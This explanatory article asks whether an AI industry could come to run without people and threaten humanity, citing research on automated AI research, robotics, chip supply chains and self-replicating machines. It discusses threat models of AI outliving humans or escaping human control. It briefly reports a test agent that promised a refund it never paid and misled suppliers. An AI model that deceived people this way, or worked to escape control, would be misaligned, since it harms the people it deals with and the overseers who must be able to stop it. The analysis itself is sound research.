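# Could an AI industry become independent of humanity and threaten it?

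## What would it mean for an AI industry to be independent of humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that used to take human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or steering a car. The AI industry is everything that produces this software and keeps it running, including AI companies, data centers, chip factories, power stations, mines and investors. It would stop without people. Some researchers expect that to change, because AI systems and robots are taking over more of the work of making AI systems and robots. If these researchers are right, the industry could eventually run and grow without people, and people could be unable to stop it.

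### The layers of the industry

At the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs and sells AI chips, described AI as a five-layer cake. From the bottom up, the layers are energy, chips and computing infrastructure, cloud data centres, AI models, and applications (Quartz, 2026). Huang called building all this the largest infrastructure buildout in human history, according to NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*.

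Applications such as chatbots and coding assistants run on a model, which is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce a model by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model does well on enormous amounts of text and other data. A model can be copied as easily as any other file, but running it is expensive because every running copy needs processors. Companies keep thousands of these chips in data centres, which are warehouses with a heavy power supply and extensive cooling. The chips are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, where lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. All of these steps use electricity.

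Huang's cake leaves out many of the inputs that its layers depend on. Silicon wafers start as high-purity quartz from specialised mines. Power stations need fuel, turbines and repair crews, and somebody has to make the lithography machines and drive the trucks. Firms and finance connect the chain by paying each part for what it supplies. It is hard to say where the chain ends. The editor Clara Collier raises this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Collier finds it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. This matters for independence because a fab with no workers still depends on people if it buys its chemicals from a plant full of workers.

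### Three senses of independence

An industry can be independent of people materially, economically, or in the sense that they no longer control it. People often switch between these meanings when arguing about AI.

Material independence means that the industry could maintain and copy itself with no human work. A partial version already exists in "lights-out" factories, where machines make parts with no workers present. Few plants run this way all the time, and even those rely on people elsewhere to supply the metal and design the machines. A factory that runs all night without workers still has no control over its owner, who can cut the power at any moment and lose only the output.

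Independence from control means that people could no longer redirect or stop the industry without causing more harm than they would accept. A large bank can be in this position even though people run it. A government could close the bank, but that would freeze the accounts of households and firms and might bring down other banks, so governments tend to rescue such a bank instead, as several did in 2008. Similarly, almost any machine can be switched off, but that is of little use if a hospital, a payroll and a power grid would stop working too.

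An AI industry would be economically independent if it could keep operating and investing without people buying its products, lending it their savings or spending their wages. For example, a mine could sell ore to a robot maker, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity back to the mine, with all three paying for their expansion out of earnings. The blogger Scott Alexander has called an economy of this kind "ascended", and the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web" of automated companies is a similar idea. Such a loop could still depend on people in other ways. It might employ a few hundred human repairers, though it would not need their spending, and a government could shut it down by withdrawing the mine's licence. Conversely, an industry could use robots for every job and still be economically dependent on people if it relied on their subscriptions and pension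 savings, since it would shrink when the customers left.

Although these conditions are separate, one can affect another. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024) of the University of Tokyo connects work to control. He argues that the ability to sustain oneself in the physical world is fundamentally different from intelligence. Software is easy to copy and store, but it does nothing without hardware, and hardware wears out. As long as people do the maintenance, they have leverage, and Yamakawa notes that humanity might deliberately delay self-sustaining AI to keep that leverage. But he also sees a risk that, if AI systems are meant to go on existing, keeping them dependent could set them and people against each other.

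Humans might not control an AI industry even if it depended on them. Lee describes a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He hopes nobody would put up with this, but he thinks it would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable price.

### Self-sufficient AI

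*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) gives the most concrete account of what material independence would look like. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems together with the physical equipment that sustains them: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

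Passing it would take several different abilities. The AIs would have to keep the power on, using robots that can find and repair faults in power stations, cables and buildings, and later replace whole machines as they wear out. The definition also requires them to make more copies of themselves. Cotra supposes that they could make some at first by improving their software, for instance by distilling themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those gains would run out. Further growth would need more chips, and therefore robots that mine quartz, make wafers, etch circuits, put up buildings and construct new power sources.

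The word "indefinitely" makes the test much harder still. Over a long enough period of growth, the AIs would run out of particular materials and power sources and have to find others. They would also need to cope with the heat and pollution from their factories and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which disturb the Earth's magnetic field and can knock out power grids. Much of this would require science that people have not done yet. Cotra expects the growth to stop only at hard physical limits, which she thinks probably lie beyond Earth.

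An AI system could be capable enough for all of this and the industry could still fail the test, because the test concerns the equipment that exists at the time. In Cotra's example, AI could run power stations through robots, but people still do the work. If those people died, the AIs would have to build a robot workforce before the grid failed, and they might or might not find an ingenious way to do it.

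Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage because it exposes an important disagreement. She expects AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can handle them, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Lee's experience of reporting on robots suggests that automation could take longer. He visited Starship's sidewalk delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company is far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Because the technology already worked, Lee suspects that reliability, repair work and thin margins held them back. Collier replies that the financial incentive to automate a chip fab is much stronger and clearer than the incentive to automate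 lunch deliveries. That seems right for fabs, but less obviously so for the thousands of mundane suppliers further up the supply chain.

Cotra prefers her test to the more familiar milestone of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shortly before she wrote her essay, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. But she thought the argument was not worth having, because people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. Two people can agree that AGI has arrived and still expect completely different futures. They are less likely to misunderstand each other about whether robots could keep chip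 factories running after a plague. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that robots will be able to do this within ten years.

Her other reason is that AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so anyone worried about human extinction has a reason to watch for steps towards self-sufficiency. This applies only to systems that act to outlast people. A human attacker using AI as a weapon, or an AI system that does not value its own survival, could do enormous damage well before AI is self-sufficient.

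Cotra concedes that there would probably be an ambiguous period when robots did most of the work, people did odd jobs, and nobody was sure how replaceable those people were. For that reason, she and Lee also discuss weaker milestones based on the required human workforce, meaning the number of people without whom the AI industry would stop running or growing. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary now, and she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. It also matters whether those people need expertise or could follow an AI system's directions. An AI population that needed a million skilled workers would need a functioning society to supply them, but one that needed a few hundred could perhaps get by with volunteers or people it had coerced.

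Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI. In a post that Coinlive reported, he called an AI system AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation independently after all humans suddenly disappeared. Buterin assumes the AI has a robot body, while Cotra requires that the robots already exist, along with the mines and fabs behind them, so an AI system could meet Buterin's definition years before it met Cotra's. Buterin admitted that his definition is very hard to measure, but he values it because he thinks it marks the point at which AI stops being a tool that constantly needs people and becomes something alive that can look after itself. He finds that prospect frightening because of the risk of losing control.

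### Butler's machines and Dick's factories

The idea is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its argument to machinery. He suggested that machines had developed through their usefulness to people, much as animals and plants had through natural selection, and that people were thereby creating their own successors.

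Butler then applied a test much like Cotra's. "Were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse", he wrote, because machines depended entirely on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs. He observed that machinery was already helping to make machinery, but thought that a "fertile union between two steam engines" was a long way off.

Butler did not think the machines' dependence on people made people safe. The letter predicts that machines will hold supremacy over the world and keep people as people keep horses and dogs, treating them well because the machines need them. It ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that people are already enslaved. The tone is half joking, but the letter takes a precise position, that machines could not last without people and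 people could nevertheless no longer get rid of them. Butler recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. *Erewhon* appeared in 1872 and describes a country whose inhabitants have destroyed their advanced machines for fear that the machines would supplant them.

In his short story *Autofac* (1955), Philip K. Dick imagined machines that can reproduce. Engineers have set up a worldwide network of automatic factories to supply the population during a world war. The war is over and the survivors want to run things themselves, but the institute that controlled the network failed to pass on the means of giving it orders. Three men try to get a response from the network. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. When they complain that the milk is "pizzled", a meaningless word, the network sends a machine that can talk.

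One of the men, O'Neill, asks the machine to shut the network down. It replies that the factories will stop only when their output duplicates production elsewhere, and that regular sampling has found none. There is none because the network holds all the equipment. The network has also used up half a dozen basic minerals. When the people in the room beat the machine to pieces, a repair team collects the parts and an exact duplicate walks in. By the end of the story, a factory is sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories.

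Dick's network meets all three tests of independence. It repairs and reproduces itself, delivers goods whether or not anyone wants them, and carries on after people have told it to stop. It is dangerous without being hostile to anyone, because it is following an old order to supply the population, nobody can satisfy its rule for stopping, and it uses the same raw materials that the survivors need.

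### When would independence be a global threat?

A threat is global if it could end in human extinction or in a permanent, worldwide loss of human control. Mass unemployment, a financial crash or a lethal industrial accident would be serious but would not meet this definition. Neither would a loss of control that people could later reverse, or one confined to a single country. The definition includes loss of control as well as extinction because, as Cotra points out, AI systems could take over without killing everyone. It also covers outcomes that might not feel like disasters. Butler thought that domesticated people would probably be better off than before, but domestication would still count because they could never again decide to live differently.

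For the AI industry to threaten the world by becoming independent, four things would have to be true: machines could do all the work the industry needs, people would set them to do it, people could not then stop the industry, and the industry would harm people on the scale just defined. Each requires a different kind of evidence. Whether machines could do the work is an engineering question, and whether companies and governments would hand it over depends on profit and rivalry. Whether people could stop the industry is partly a technical question and partly a political one. Whether it would harm them depends a good deal on alignment, which means how far an AI system pursues what its developers, owners or users intend, though Dick's factories do harm while following their instructions exactly.

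Each claim builds on the ones before it, so doubt accumulates. If each of the four links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the links before it, the whole chain would have about a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about 6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out ways the danger could arise without every link holding. People could lose control of the industry while it still needed millions of them, as in Lee's society of earpieces, so proof that robots will never master some essential job would lower the danger without removing it.

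## What does the AI industry still need people for?

Whether machines could do all the AI industry's work depends partly on what people do in it today. Governments publish how many electricians and miners there are, but not how many the AI industry could lose before it stopped. The evidence is best for AI research, because the leading companies have started to measure their own work, and it gets sparser further down the supply chain.

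### AI research

People at AI companies choose which ideas to test, write code, start training runs on thousands of chips, watch the runs for faults and work out what the results mean. AI now writes most of the code at some of these companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). He added that engineers had moved from prompting AI for pieces of code to supervising teams of agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps.

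Experts disagree about what the heavy use of AI in the labs means. According to *When AI Builds AI*, an account by Toner, Beers and colleagues of a workshop on automating AI research, some observers take it as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software.

METR tries to settle the matter by measuring the length of the tasks AI can finish. It gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and compares the models' results with how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in about half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and estimated that horizons are doubling about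 every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about one hour.

Estimates for such long tasks are uncertain. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The new set has more long tasks, but the trend is still more reliable than any single figure.

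A bigger reservation is that the 27 hours applies to tasks with checkable answers. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best where a program can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Somebody who picks a new research direction may not know for months whether it was a good one. METR therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

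Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, shows the same unevenness. The company found that AI was automating some parts of its research, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. According to a Russian-language article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI had written more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but engineers had handed only 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to an agent, up from 7.5 per cent in April. People still had to steer or contribute to the rest, and they checked every change before release. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

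DeepMind's finding that research had not sped up is less firm. It relied heavily on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. The company's index of model quality, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month after. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data could not rule out either a real acceleration or none.

Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His statement conflicts less with the October figures than it seems to, because he was describing AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug models, and those figures also show a great deal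 of help. DeepMind had released more models in the meantime, so its research may also have changed. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the October one, and the head of a company in a race has reason to make its progress sound fast. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he said in the same interview that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control.

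OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents are weak at research judgment and planning experiments. They also need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

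These rates are much lower than METR's results suggest. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in a real workplace. He finds that the length of task on which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

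Part of this gap arises because METR times good programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert who already knows it could be up to ten times faster. At a success rate of about half, the gap between METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's two to four hours is roughly tenfold. At 80 per cent it is several times larger, so Naam is right that the difference in experience does not explain the whole gap. The 80 per cent threshold also matters more for independence, because somebody has to find and fix the failures.

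The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

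Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, found that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though spending also covers other things. Whatever the cause, people were still running the research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's researchers used the models mostly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

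These numbers don't show how many researchers the industry could do without, partly because a company could use the time AI saves either to employ fewer people or to do more research with the same people. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Snap cut its planned headcount as soon as AI was writing 65 per cent of its code, according to Semafor. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Yet OpenAI also increased the human work it put into safety research by 77 per cent between January and September 2026.

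AI research also differs from the other jobs in the chain because the industry could keep running for a while without it. If every AI researcher resigned, the existing models would stop improving but would keep working as long as engineers maintained the systems, whereas the models would stop working if every electrician resigned.

### Running a business

Companies also need people to set prices, choose suppliers and notice when they are losing money. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried giving that work to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. For about a month in spring 2025, it ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and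 acted as its wholesalers.

The agent's shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold novelty metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and on 1 April it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

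Anthropic repeated the experiment later in 2025 with newer models, better software for tracking customers and stock, and a second agent as chief executive. By Anthropic's account, the weeks with losses largely disappeared. The chief executive did not help much, but procedures did, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Customers could still persuade the agent to make mistakes. One proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, and the agent was willing until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading onion futures. The Wall Street Journal then tried a version in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

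Models do better in simulation. Andon Labs's Vending-Bench gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, against about $5,500 for the previous best model. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn more than $60,000. The agent made some of its profit by promising a customer a refund and never paying it, and by misleading suppliers to get lower prices.

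Then, in spring 2026, Andon Labs leased a real shop in San Francisco and put an agent in charge. The agent advertised jobs and hired staff. This is close to Lee's society of earpieces on a very small scale, with software managing people who do the physical work.

Cotra thinks agents fail at long, open-ended projects because they lag behind people in on-the-job learning and long-term memory. That fits the first shop, where the agent would agree to stop giving discounts and start again a few days later. The models in these experiments are old, and METR's pilot suggests that newer ones are considerably more useful. But an office shop is much easier to run than a data centre. A data-centre operator has to deal with contractors, regulators and local opposition, and a mistake can cost millions.

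### Data centres and power

Most of the human work in a data centre happens before it opens. Electricians, pipefitters, steelworkers and crane operators build the halls, connect the power and install the cooling. In autumn 2025, more than 6,000 people were working in Abilene, Texas, on the site that OpenAI's partners were building for its Stargate programme. A finished data centre needs a far smaller staff, mostly technicians and security guards. The AI industry's need for builders therefore depends on how fast it grows. If growth stopped, most builders could leave without any model going offline.

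Repair is a smaller job but a permanent one. Researchers at Meta reported in their 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that 419 unexpected faults interrupted 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, or roughly one every three hours. Only three needed significant manual intervention, because software detected the rest and restarted the run. But restarting a run does not mend a broken processor. Technicians still have to replace faulty machines, and without them the supply of working processors would gradually shrink.

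Power workers are harder to assign to the AI industry, because the same grid serves everybody. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that all data centres together used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. But a data centre could not run on 1.5 per cent of the grid's workers, because somebody has to maintain the whole line from the power station, however many customers share it. Computers already do much of the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand, but people still repair lines after storms, replace transformers and overhaul turbines.

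According to the IEA, about 76 million people worked in energy worldwide in 2024, including in oil, gas and vehicle manufacturing. Employers told the agency that they were short of electricians, line workers and plant operators. Several AI companies have put gas turbines beside their data centres to rely less on the grid, but they still need the turbines, and three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large ones.

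### Chip factories and tacit knowledge

A modern chip factory is one of the most automated workplaces in the world. Vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software routes each box. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. Many of them are engineers and technicians who maintain the machines, trace defects and adjust the hundreds of steps a wafer goes through.

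The factory's suppliers need people as well. The Dutch company ASML employs about 44,000 people and is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC uses for its finest circuits. Each of those machines has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has around 5,000 suppliers.

Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that nobody has written down. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. If all the capable people who remained could not recover that knowledge quickly, AI systems might not manage it either.

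Cotra has two answers. The first is that AI systems would already have the knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable and companies would have trained AI on it while the worker was still there. The second is that more intelligent systems could work it out again by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

TSMC's expansion into Arizona is a milder version of Lee's thought experiment. In 2023 the company delayed its first plant there from 2024 to 2025, saying that it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Even with all its own manuals, TSMC could not just hire capable people and start. By early 2025, however, the plant was making advanced chips, and US officials said that their quality matched Taiwan's. Experts who go to a new site can evidently pass on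 their tacit knowledge within a few years, but in Lee's scenario no experts are left to do so.

For that reason, Cotra's first answer seems the stronger of the two. A machine that has done a job for years does not need to rediscover how to do it. But this answer relies on companies automating these jobs, and Lee wonders whether they would gain much. He expects factories have already automated most of the routine work, and that people remain because machines break at night and somebody has to know how to fix them. Replacing those people would save their salaries, he says, but might not make the factory run much faster.

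Cotra replies that the benefit would be more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects. Collier points out that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chip production back to the US. Lee agrees that more factories would be very profitable, but suspects that the hard part is passing on expertise, a problem that robots would not solve by themselves. He also says he does not know enough about the industry to hold a strong view.

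So the disagreement is about whether AI systems can pick up this expertise by working alongside the people who have it. Factories record enormous amounts of data from their machines, which gives some reason to think they can. There is less reason to think that the data include everything an experienced technician notices. AI systems would also have to learn the work of ASML's suppliers, many of which make a few specialised parts and have much less to spend on automation than TSMC.

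### Mines and materials

Some mines are highly automated. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still maintain the vehicles and handle explosives. This approach suits huge mines that dig one material for decades in countries with high wages.

People still mine some of the metal in computers largely by hand. Miners in Rubaya, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, work this way and produce about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum, which is used in the small capacitors on circuit boards. The World Bank estimated in 2020 that about 45 million people worldwide worked in small-scale mining of all kinds. Labour in such mines is cheap, so their owners have little reason to buy robots.

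Other materials come from very few places. Mines around the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the high-purity quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, mining stopped for weeks while people restored the power and cleared the roads. To restart mining without people, robots would have had to do that work as well as operate the mines.

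Collier raises the same worry about the many suppliers whose work nobody is in a hurry to automate. Cotra guesses that general-purpose robots, rather than a special machine for each job, will take over many of these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program through the same broad training. If she is right, the low profit in automating any single job matters less, because the robot will exist anyway. Whether engineers can build such a robot, and make it cheap enough to repair that it could replace a miner, is a separate question.

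### Finance and law

People also decide how the industry spends its money. In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its forecast for 2026 spending from $190 billion to around $205 billion, which will go largely to AI infrastructure, according to Mathur. Executives propose spending like this, boards approve it, and bankers and lawyers negotiate the loans, land purchases and power contracts. People still sign the agreements, though AI can draft many of the documents and probably analyse most of the risks.

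In many cases, the AI industry needs people because the law requires them. Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent. Federal rules also require licensed human operators in the control rooms of nuclear power stations.

These jobs differ from the technician's or the miner's because a machine might be able to do a director's work and still not be allowed to, whereas no machine can yet do everything a technician does. They would not count under Cotra's test, since nobody would be left to enforce company law if every human died. But while people are alive, such laws could keep a person in a position to refuse long after the industry had stopped needing that person's skill. The laws could also become a formality if the director approved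 whatever an AI system recommended.

### Counting the people

The required human workforce includes people in all these layers, which is why it would be hard to improve on Cotra's guess of tens of millions. TSMC and ASML together employ perhaps 130,000 people, so nearly all of the tens of millions must work further from chipmaking, in power, construction, transport, mining and the ordinary manufacturing that supplies them.

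How many of those people count depends on the method of counting. The measure is about what would happen if the people were gone, so it includes the whole line crew that keeps a data centre supplied with power. Counting workers in proportion to what AI buys from each industry would include only a tiny share of the grid's workers. The number also depends on how long the industry has to last. Without people to run it, a power grid could fail within days, while the loss of chip factories would take years to show, as existing processors wore out.

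Cotra wants a map of the supply chain, which would help to settle such questions, but nobody has yet produced one. She suggests starting with how much of the physical work at TSMC and in power production robots already do. If her timeline is right, robots should take over more of these tasks in the next few years.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about how few people an AI industry could run on before it needs none. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people, directed through earpieces, could keep an AI population going. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. Cotra then clarifies that she means millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with thousands of people filling the gaps, like the worker in an almost fully automated factory who picks things up and puts them down.

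Lee argues that even if robots did 99 per cent of each job, the people doing the last 1 per cent could not all live in one town, because the work is scattered all over the world. If the industry needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the robot cannot. Other people have to climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. Lee does not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions, but he is confident that it would be more than thousands.

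A rough calculation supports him, at least while the gaps remain. Suppose that the industry needs 30 million people now and that machines come to do 99 per cent of their work. If the remaining tasks were easy to combine, 300,000 people could do them. Machines would have to do 99.99 per cent of the work to reduce that number to 3,000. The industry would need more people if the tasks were scattered or if it grew. Lee expects it to grow, as companies automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand. An industry that automated 99 per cent of its work and became a hundred times larger would need as many people as it did at the start.

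But Lee's argument is about manual labor, and Cotra's thousand people would also be unskilled. The industry could stop needing human expertise much earlier than it stops needing human hands, since a worker taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece does not have to know how a transformer works. Today's chip engineers are so hard to replace because of their expertise. If AI systems supplied that expertise, almost any healthy adult could do the remaining work after some instruction, and the industry could need tens of millions of people while being able to replace any one of them.

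## Could machines make every machine they need?

Machines that could do every worker's job would still wear out. Other machines would have to build their replacements, and those machines would need replacing too. An AI industry could do without people only if its machines could together replace every machine it used, including the ones that build other machines.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

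In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, asked whether a machine could in principle make a copy of itself. Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as they are, but there was a reason to doubt that machines could do the same. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last.

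*The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), a lecture given in 1948, describes a design that gets around this. Machine A can build any other machine, given a full set of instructions. Machine B copies instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the machine that the instructions describe, makes B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C themselves, the three build a second set that contains its own copy of the instructions, so it can do the same.

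The design also overcomes the old objection that a machine containing a complete description of itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann's instructions describe only A, B and C. The machine follows them once to build the offspring and then copies them without interpreting them, so they never have to describe themselves. Living cells turned out to use DNA in much the same way.

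Von Neumann thought that a machine needed some minimum number of parts before it could make its equal or something more complex. With fewer parts, it could make only things simpler than itself. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he guessed that the number was in the millions, though he admitted that he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann's design for a self-replicating machine assumed an unlimited supply of ready-made girders, switches, artificial muscles and welding devices, and he set aside the question of fuel. He acknowledged that assuming the parts threw out half of the problem, and that "it may be the more important half". That half covers most of the AI industry, including the mines, the refineries and the factories that make components.

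### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a team of engineers to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the team's proposal to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would unfold into a factory 120 metres across. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements, and other machines would cast and cut the parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The factory would produce 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy of itself.

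The 100 tons and the one year were both trial values. When the team estimated the components separately, its figures for the chemical plant alone ranged from 15 to 76 tons. The team called its figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

The growth figures depend just as heavily on assumptions. If each factory built one copy of itself a year, the factories would produce about 13 million tons a year after 18 working years. If all the finished factories helped build each new one, they would produce about 3.7 billion tons a year, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. The team's table allows two calendar years for each working year, so the 18 working years would take 36 years.

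The study's most useful idea is closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable. Engineers called the remaining items "vitamin parts" because a factory would need them in small amounts but could not make them. Examples included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to send from Earth.

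Closing the gaps is difficult because a machine added to make one missing part, such as a ball bearing, may itself contain parts that the factory cannot make. The list of parts stops growing only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds and each requires an average of 0.5 new kinds, the list grows to 2,000. At an average of 0.9, it grows to 10,000.

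The team was confident that the list of machines needed eventually ends, because human industry already makes all of its own machines. That is good evidence that machines can do this with people running them. It is weaker evidence about whether machines could do it alone, or how small such a system could be, and the team acknowledged in its report that nobody knew the minimum size.

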